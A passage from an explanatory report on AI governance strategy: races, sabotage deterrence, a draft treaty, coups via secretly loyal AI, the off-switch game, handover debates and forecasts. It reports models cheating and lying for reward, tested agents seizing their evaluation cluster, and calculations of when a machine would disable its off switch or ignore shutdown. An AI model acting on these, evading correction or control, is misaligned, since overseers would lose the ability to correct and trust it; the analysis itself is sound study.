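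Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "Situational Awareness" (2024) that the American government would become deeply involved in building superintelligence, in something like the Manhattan Project. He expected this because the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted much tighter security at the laboratories so that China could not steal the results. He also argued that a long lead would make development safer, because a country that was a year or two ahead, rather than a month or two, could stop to fix problems.

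Amodei described a looser version in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead by securing its supply of chips, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would then offer other countries a share in the benefits if they joined. His later writing emphasizes restraint more. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), he called for limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones, partly because rules coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. These positions are compatible if having a lead makes slowing down feasible.

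How much a lead can reduce risk depends on how fast safety research goes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a leader who uses a six-month lead for this research will reduce the risk to 19%, and one who uses a two-year lead will reduce it to 16%. If research removes 70% a year, the fastest rate in Bostrom's model of when to launch, six months is enough to reach 11%. So a lead of a few months is valuable only if safety research speeds up sharply near the end and the leader pauses development to do it.

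Trying to gain the lead may also raise the risk. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) and found that the danger can grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggest that officials racing for superintelligence might accept a risk above 10% because losing to a rival would seem worse. They contrast this with the first atomic test, before which some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

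### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let anyone take decisive control. An American project to build superintelligence in the desert would be visible to satellites and open to attack. China would be in as much danger as the United States if the Americans lost control of their AI, and at America's mercy if they kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it finished, and that the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one.

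They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists. A state could begin by spying on a rival's project, then bribe insiders or quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply of a data centre and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Defence is difficult because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

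If every government expects this, none will risk seeking a monopoly, and no treaty is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues would still make the standoff safer by placing data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance which responses count as more serious, and keeping AI chips away from terrorists. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

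The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A missile launch is a distinct event, while the automation of AI research happens gradually, so a rival would have to decide at what point to attack. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. The rival therefore risks either starting a conflict over a harmless project or waiting for clear evidence until it is too late.

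Deterrence also brings back the unilateralist's curse, but now the most frightened rival decides for everyone instead of the boldest developer. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". If five rivals each have a 10% chance of wrongly seeing a mortal threat, the chance of at least one needless attack is again 41%. Inspections would reduce the 10%, which is probably the best reason to want them.

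### An agreement to stop

Others prefer an explicit ban to an unspoken standoff. In *Keep the Future Human (2023)*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls on humanity to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He points out that narrow systems, which can already beat any human at particular tasks such as Go, differ in kind, and that people can have them without building AGI or superintelligence.

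The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition meant to include nearly every country. The two would initially make up its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

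The limits apply to the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into training a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
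| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit on computing power is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, since many are already public, but nobody could improve them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but they use computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

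A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so after five years a training run of a permitted size could achieve what now takes about 243 times as much computation. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient general-purpose AI, new ways of training AI outside monitored sites and better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching research on the prohibited list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative.

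To make verification possible, every country would first have to find all clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to declared sites within 120 days. Anyone with a smaller cluster could keep it. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and about two years to reach the upper one. At the declared sites, inspectors could watch the chips in person, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

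Finding secret research is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people may be critical, so governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A country could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

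Enforcement begins with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, a member country could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. It would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat was over, and it could not use the strike as a pretext for conquest. The other members would agree not to treat such a strike as aggression.

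Two of these provisions seem poorly matched to their purpose. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Both would still have their own intelligence services and the inspectors at declared sites, but challenge inspections are mainly meant for secret sites. Any member with "credible evidence" may launch a military strike without the council's consent, and the council reviews it afterwards. That exposes the treaty to the same curse as deterrence by sabotage. It would be safer to let either power call an inspection alone and to require a joint decision before a strike, at least when there is time for one.

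The draft also became outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that using existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use models, which is more intrusive and harder to verify. In November 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, which suggests that AI has reached that threshold or is close to it.

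### What each plan has to assume

| Plan | What its supporters must know | Alignment | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Which act would stop every other project, and when to perform it | Good enough for one enormous task, before anyone else builds a comparable system | Do not catch up, steal the system or attack it first |
| National project or coalition with a lead | How large the lead is, and when to spend it on safety | Solvable within the length of the lead | Stay behind, and tolerate the prospect of losing |
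| Deterrence by sabotage | Which projects are dangerous, early enough to stop them | Can be unsolved, since the aim is to gain time | Fear sabotage, and don't answer it with war |
| Treaty ban | Where the chips are, and which research is dangerous | Can be unsolved, but needs progress during the halt if the ban is ever to end | Accept inspection, and keep their word for years or decades |

The two plans for winning require confidence that somebody can align a superintelligence under time pressure. Someone who is unsure about alignment has reason to prefer restraint, but restraint depends on how governments behave, which is also hard to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification toothless, and expect states to break one that isn't backed by the threat of force. Scher and colleagues include both verification and force in their draft treaty. The two plans for restraint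 are therefore more similar than they seem, and a treaty with inspectors would make deterrence less likely to go wrong.

### How much surveillance would a ban need?

A ban on large training runs does not require the surveillance that Bostrom thought a fully vulnerable world would need. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Very few private individuals own more than 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues compare the inspections a ban would need with those at nuclear plants, where the American regulator already stations two permanent inspectors at each commercial site.

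Surveillance would grow if the ban on research failed. With the computation needed for a given result falling to a third each year, in about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 can do now. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. So a supporter of the treaty who dislikes mass surveillance has to hope that controls on a few thousand researchers will be enough. Those controls could plausibly stop work that needs large experiments, but they are much less likely to stop a new idea that a handful of people could test on common hardware.

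The controls on researchers are a serious drawback in themselves. People would have to account for their work to American and Chinese interviewers, and some could go to prison for publishing a more efficient algorithm. Democracies have accepted similar restrictions for nuclear secrets, but nuclear physics never had as many uses in ordinary business as machine learning does. Whether the controls are justified depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is without the ban. They are easy to defend if the chance is 10%, which Scher and colleagues take as a common estimate, but many people would reject them if it were 0.1%.

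### What if the controller is the danger?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the worst abuse of decisive control in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. AI systems could replace them. A head of state or chief executive might give important work to AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a secret loyalty that remains after the government or army adopts them. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or hacking.

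All three dangers grow when one project has far better AI than anyone else, so the argument is strongest against control gained by winning the race. Better alignment does not help, because the AI would be doing what the people controlling it wanted. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to assist in coups, that outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. A government project could adopt all these measures, and courts and legislators might oversee it better than they oversee a private company. But these safeguards would have to restrain the people in charge of the project while it was working in secret and in a hurry.

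Scher and colleagues use the same fear to support a ban. If a company builds superintelligence on the present course, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it. A ban's strongest advantage over a race for the lead is that it leaves no superintelligence to seize. But it would also let the two founding members of the Executive Council amend the treaty by agreement between themselves, while everyone else could only make recommendations. Those two members might come to value the ban because it keeps other countries weak. One suggested condition for ending the ban is a global project to build advanced AI with due caution, so the question of who controls it would return later.

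An honest controller can also be wrong. It would lack the knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could have, and its mistakes would affect everyone at once. Under MIRI's draft, both powers must agree to relax the rules. If each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 19% chance of the ban outlasting its purpose. The draft lets countries withdraw, which limits that danger but also allows a country to leave because it wants to resume the race. The draft also sets a fixed review date at three years, but this helps only if the council has said beforehand what evidence would change its mind. Scher and colleagues suggest some, including a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years.

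### The China argument in late 2026

"If we don't do it, China will" is the most common argument for racing, and a rough calculation shows when it holds. Suppose the American government values building superintelligence safely itself at 100, China doing so at 50, nobody building it at 90, and a catastrophe at zero. If China will certainly build it, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, staying out is worth 45. Racing is then the better choice for the United States if it expects to win and the risk of catastrophe is below 55%. If China would stop too, staying out is worth 90, and racing makes sense only if the risk is below 10%. Chinese officials can make the same calculation about the United States, so each side's willingness to gamble comes mostly from its belief that the other will not stop.

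Scher and colleagues, who want a halt more than almost anyone, estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years. On these estimates, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would gain only about six months by itself, which is a good argument against stopping alone.

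The short lead also counts against racing. Bostrom, like Kapoor and Narayanan, thinks the leaders are only months ahead. A winner could therefore do little safety work before launching and might not stay ahead long enough to control anything. Hendrycks and colleagues add that protecting a model against the best foreign spies is implausible, so a single theft could erase the lead. The recent acceleration might change this. If AI now doubles the speed of progress in American companies and Chinese ones do not keep up, a six-month lead is worth what a one-year lead used to be. But METR's figures cover only Anthropic, so they can't show whether Chinese developers have sped up too.

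President Trump still treats a Chinese victory as the main danger. Wang, who helped to write the case for deterrence in 2025 and now runs Meta's AI work, has since shifted to warning about AI self-improvement that no country could control. McKee-Reid's reply to the argument about China is that the Chinese worry about extinction too. This is relevant because the argument depends on a rival's behaviour being fixed, and an agreement would be an attempt to change it. Shared fear would not be enough for an agreement, because China would also have to open its data centres to American inspectors, and the United States would have to open its own and give up its lead.

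Enemies have accepted such terms before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear forces, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But the negotiations took nine years, on and off, and covered missiles that both sides already knew how to count. If superintelligence is as close as Wang believes, governments would have to settle a harder agreement in much less time.

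## Should people keep control of machines that may come to know better?

Treaties, bans and races for the lead all aim to keep people in charge of AI. But a system that far exceeds human abilities might come to judge better than people what is good for them, and anyone humble about their own values has to consider letting it decide. Humility is also a reason to refuse, because people could be wrong about the machine's values as well as their own, and might be unable to take back control.

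### Distrust of other minds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, examined the urge to control AI in a series of essays, "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI" (2024). He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and considered them friends. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's wish to be gentle towards creatures so unlike himself, but also keeps in mind the danger they posed.

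He finds a far less trusting attitude in Yudkowsky's writing and calls it "deep atheism". On this view, nobody is looking after the world, and greater intelligence doesn't make a mind kind. If two minds have slightly different values and one gains the power to remake the world, the other may find almost nothing worthwhile in the result. So people can't safely let an AI with different values take charge.

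Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people too. Two friends who agree today might disagree badly if each had a thousand years to think. Someone who fully accepted the argument would have to distrust anyone else who might direct a superintelligence, and perhaps their own future self. Their safest course would be to seize control now and lock in their present values. Everyone else could reason the same way, so distrust of machines can easily become a struggle between people.

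Carlsmith thinks the distrust is partly right. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people who fear AI are prejudiced against minds unlike their own. Carlsmith replies that the AI systems in these scenarios have strange tastes but also kill people and take their things, and that people may defend themselves against this without despising anyone for being different.

Carlsmith objects to going from self-defence to controlling everything, partly because a person who would override everyone else for the sake of an ideal has started to resemble the machine they feared. People with very different goals mostly live together by accepting rules against theft and violence, leaving each other alone and compromising. Carlsmith would like to extend these habits to AI where possible, partly because AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case total control over them could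 be a serious wrong.

This position is attractive, but such habits have worked best among people who need one another or can at least fight back. A superintelligence might not need people at all. They would then rely on it to respect their boundaries for their own sake, and nobody yet knows how to build or recognize such a system.

### Choices that later generations cannot undo

Seizing control to protect one's present values would be a form of lock-in. Past rulers who tried to make their society's values permanent had to rely on successors, who changed their minds or lost wars. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022) that AI could remove this obstacle. A digital system can store many copies of its goals and check them against each other for errors, so an institution run by such systems could in principle pursue the same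 goals for millions of years.

The worry arises because people have often been wrong about values they felt sure of. For most of recorded history, few thinkers objected to slavery as such. If a ruler in 1700 could have made the values of the time permanent, slavery might still be legal. People today probably hold some moral beliefs that are just as bad, and they can't tell which ones.

But some lock-in seems desirable. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amending its protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen what a government could do without such a limit. And an institution strong enough to prevent lock-in forever would itself be a form of lock-in. So a humble person can't oppose all lock-in. They might want to entrench a few things, such as later generations' freedom to argue and change course, while accepting that even this choice could be a mistake.

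In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. This is the argument from option value again, except that people would be waiting to learn about values instead of facts.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose a century of reflection would raise the chance of choosing good values from 60% to 80%. With a 0.2% risk each year that a disaster or a coup will end the process, the overall chance of success is about 65%, so waiting is worthwhile. With a 0.3% risk each year, it is 59%, slightly worse than choosing at once.

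Hanson objected in 2021 that only a powerful world government could stop everyone from making irreversible changes during such a long reflection. Its officials would also have to decide which changes were irreversible and when the reflection was over, so the wait could produce the lock-in its supporters wanted to avoid. A more modest version would postpone only a handful of choices. That would need much less enforcement, but building superintelligence would probably be one of those choices, so even this version would need something like the treaties that governments have yet to negotiate. People might also reflect for centuries and still disagree.

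### A machine that is unsure what people want

Developers could instead try to build some of this humility into the machine. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled a machine that tries to serve a person but isn't sure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

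Let U be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only if U is above 0. Waiting for the person's decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with negative values replaced by 0. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best the machine can do without asking.

Suppose a machine is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the machine first lets a faultless person decide whether to switch it off, the bad action never happens, so deferring has an expected value of 6. The machine therefore has a good reason to leave the off switch alone even if nobody forces it to, because the person's decision carries information the machine lacks.

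Real people make mistakes. If the person wrongly blocks a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, with probability e, deferring is worth

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e.

With an error rate of 20%, that value is 4. At 40% it is 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the machine would calculate that it could serve the person better by disabling the switch.

More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good, and suppose that p is at least one-half and that the possible gain and loss are equal. Deferring is then better than acting whenever

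e < 1 − p.

The machine should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A sensible adviser would do the same, but this rule also means that the machine may eventually lose its reason to defer.

### When the machine is surer than its overseers

A machine that is 60% sure of its plan gains from deferring to a person who errs less than 40% of the time. If it is 95% sure, the person must err less than 5% of the time, and if it is 99% sure, less than 1%. More capable machines will often have good reason to be surer, while people will find the machines' plans harder to judge. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in September that human experts cannot, or soon will not be able to, give robust guarantees that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things.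 Tools can sometimes keep people's error rate low even when they don't understand the work, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but few political or commercial plans come with a proof that tools could check.

A person who can't judge the machine's plans might approve them all. In the example, deferring to such a person is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The machine would have no reason to disable the switch, but the switch would protect nobody because the person would never use it.

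In the model, people are better off when a machine that is right more often than they are stops deferring to them, but the machine's confidence may be misplaced. Suppose it puts the chance that its plan is good at 95% when the true figure is 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts, although acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 5. Ryan Carey showed in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018) that if the designers make a mistake in specifying what people might want, the machine can become sure of something false and ignore an order to shut down.

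Deference is also worth more when the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that an action will do 10 units of good, but there is a 1% chance that it will do 1,000 units of harm. Acting is then worth −0.1 on average, while deferring to a person who is wrong 30% of the time is worth about 3.9. So a very confident machine can still have good reason to consult a fairly poor judge on the gravest decisions, provided it weighs the disaster as heavily as people would.

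Developers would therefore be unwise to let human control depend on the machine's own calculation. They can try to train it to accept correction whatever it calculates, a property researchers call corrigibility. It is unclear whether such training would still work in a far more capable system. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that present methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Christiano, who helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, adds that penalizing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

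### Humble superintelligence

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but he thinks developers could probably make it humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone.

His model of humility is a philosophy professor who teaches Kant to undergraduates. She knows far more than they do and could win any argument with them, but she still accepts that a student might be right about a particular passage. She can stay humble by imagining another expert who disagrees with her. A superintelligence could likewise imagine an equally capable system with a different view.

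A cautious machine often refrains from doing what it thinks best. It tries a small step, waits to see how others react and then reconsiders. Schwitzgebel complains that standard consequentialist ethics makes everyone "a decider for the world". That invites the unilateralist's curse, in which a single dissenter acts for everyone. A machine that first sought the support of people and other AI systems would avoid this. It would also have to persuade them honestly, by presenting both sides, because approval gained by manipulation would be worthless as a check.

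This is one reason he prefers a world with several superintelligences. Systems with different designs could join the discussion, so a machine would face real critics instead of imaginary ones. They could also help people make fewer errors. In the off-switch example, if a rival system's criticism cut the person's error rate from 40% to 20%, the value of deferring would rise from 2 to 4.

Schwitzgebel's other reason is that superintelligences would find one another hard to predict. One system may have to work through all of another's reasoning to know what the other will do. If both are using their full capacity and responding to each other, neither can do this in time. So even a superintelligence would have grounds to distrust its forecasts. Schwitzgebel compares this with the conservatism of Edmund Burke, who argued after the French Revolution that sudden change has wide effects nobody can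 foresee.

Schwitzgebel also draws on Daoism and imagines a superintelligence that values people as a nature lover values wild animals and mostly lets them be. A reader, Jared Harris, found this dangerous because such a machine might preserve whatever it found beautiful about humanity even if people objected, or steer them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The professor is a better model because she has to listen to what her students say.

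The case for several systems depends on how independent they are. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and different models might still cooperate against their overseers. In the incident Christiano discusses, many AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course, although these agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Competition is also a problem, since a company whose machines wait for approval may lose customers to one whose machines don't, and an army may lose a war for the same reason.

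*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also argues for many centres of oversight, but because of a different danger, that developers who try to make AI good for people may push everyone towards one idea of a good life. It distinguishes guidance that people have agreed to from goals that somebody else has set for them. A man who asks an AI system to help him drink less has kept control of his life, even if the system knows more about addiction than he does. If the system decided by itself that he should drink less and quietly arranged it, he would have lost some of that control, even if he ended up healthier.

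### Who wants to hand over?

In November 2026 an argument broke out over "handoverism", the view that society will, or should, let AI systems make its most important decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a big AI company who expected a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God" to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared human extinction more. After three weeks of living in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes.

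Madison Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) that a similar view was common inside Anthropic. She cited unnamed sources and an old product slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also cited remarks by Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and in 2024 imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to people.

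Other executives had already objected to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Wang had rejected a handover of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that he wanted people to keep "agency over the future". Ball told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that only some of them thought it would be good. People in the dispute often blur this distinction.

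Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if autocracy makes better or faster decisions than democracy, as its supporters have claimed for millennia. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI.

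Amodei has mixed views about AI doing particular jobs, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs. Automation will save many lives, but he might limit AI's role in building its successors and slow some deployments to give workers time to adapt. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed.

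Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all. It also cites a February interview about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day help to write it, but said he wouldn't involve them today because legislation is so slow. That does look like putting speed before legitimacy. He could answer that a company's rules for its product are not a government, but this is less convincing the more power the product has.

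His rivals' positions have difficulties too. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that human institutions should keep the leading role in running the world, but accepts that they may have to change so much that they would look "alien" to people now. That would allow people to hand over a great deal of control. Ball defended human primacy more firmly in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to a hostile account, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he was prepared to restrict information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps to nationalize the industry. Such measures might keep people in charge of AI, but only a very small group of them, which would bring the dangers of any seizure of power.

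### Driving a car and running a country

Supporters of handing control to AI often start with self-driving cars. They argue that once the figures show the cars are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving put lives at risk for the sake of being in charge. They add that humans have a poor record of preventing wars and epidemics, and that if AI could do so better than any government, it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse its help.

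Another argument for handover is that there may be no workable alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence. He thinks the companies know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer, and he concludes that someone urgently needs to find a better plan. But someone sure that superintelligence was coming could use the same reasoning to defend handover, since giving power to a carefully chosen system would be better than losing it to whichever one took it.

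The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and engineers can count crashes over millions of journeys and recall a faulty model. Governing has no such measure, because people disagree about what a government should achieve. A machine might predict perfectly what would happen if a country moved money from pensions to schools, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change was fair. If a superintelligence did have better moral judgement than people, they would have no independent way to confirm it, and a country can't run repeated trials of handing over its government to measure how often that fails.

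Self-determination is also valuable in itself. In the off-switch example, if people value making the decision themselves at 1, the error rate at which the machine should stop deferring rises from 40% to 50%. Amodei's "never" amounts to giving self-determination unlimited weight. Many people would go that far for lawmaking, but few would for air traffic control.

Ball defends human primacy by arguing that people built society and are therefore entitled to go on directing it. In his view, AI systems may join what is still a "human conversation". But this argument would weaken over time if machines did most of the later building. It also doesn't address Carlsmith's worry that AI systems may have interests of their own. The argument from consent is stronger because it doesn't depend on who built society. Billions of people would have to live under the machine's decisions without having been asked.

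### Losing control one task at a time

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but a government's work consists largely of tasks. A government might let AI assess benefit claims, then recommend prison sentences, and later draft laws that legislators have no time to read. Each step could save money and reduce errors. AI could end up governing without anyone having voted for it, and Amodei could have approved every step without contradicting himself.

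Competition adds to the pressure to give up control. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives Ball's own views and not the company's, describes a hypothetical firm whose AI systems negotiate contracts, allocate capital and make discoveries better than its human competitors can, even with AI help. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to step back. Once that happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

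Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that replacing people with AI could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They suggest that governments and companies serve people fairly well because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace still more people. Anyone who held back would lose out to competitors.

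This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured, though oil offers a partial comparison. Some governments that rely on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and allow them little say. Norway also became rich from oil but stayed democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil was found. If so, that is a reason to strengthen such institutions before AI does most of the work.

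People can also delegate in ways they can reverse. A government could give each automated task an expiry date and keep some staff who know how to do the work. It could also pay for a rival system to check the first one's results. All this takes money and time, which is why Mowshowitz's doubts about stability are hard to dismiss. A country that kept its human judges and tax inspectors working would be slower than one that didn't, and might come under pressure to give them up. But without them, its voters might elect a new government that couldn't change anything, because nobody still understood how the old decisions were made.

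## How should rules be written when forecasts are unreliable and proof may come too late?

A government that wants to keep human judges at work, or to check one AI system with another, has to require these safeguards by law before they are needed. Forecasters disagree widely about how long lawmakers have and how great the danger is, and by the time somebody proves that a system is dangerous, it may already have done harm.

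### How likely is extinction?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. From June to October, participants made estimates alone and then argued in teams. FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

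The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Months of argument had hardly narrowed the gap. FRI tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median stayed at about 0.1%. The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement, but found none that would close more than a small part of the gap.

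In 2025 FRI checked the tournament's short-range forecasts and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate individuals had much the same views on extinction as the others. These results are a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than careful forecasters predict, but we can't tell from them which group is more accurate about extinction.

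### When will AI match people?

In April and May 2026, FRI asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. FRI warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

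AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Their median date for machines that can do every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and researchers revised, attributes the later date partly to the time it takes to put machines to work. But AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The median probability respondents gave for extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

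Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They take the shared direction more seriously than any particular year. That seems right, although the methods are not fully independent, because everyone who uses them sees the same news.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forecasters predictably disagree about 2100, but in late 2026 experts also disagreed about what had happened in the previous twelve months.

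METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate. Two months before, Naam had argued that there was no sign of acceleration yet. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, summarizes Naam's other reasons for doubting that an explosion is near: AI automates only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI adds less speed than the last, and further acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but show that each unit of progress costs more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is much more bullish because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where computers can check the answers and AI went from hopeless to superhuman in a few years.

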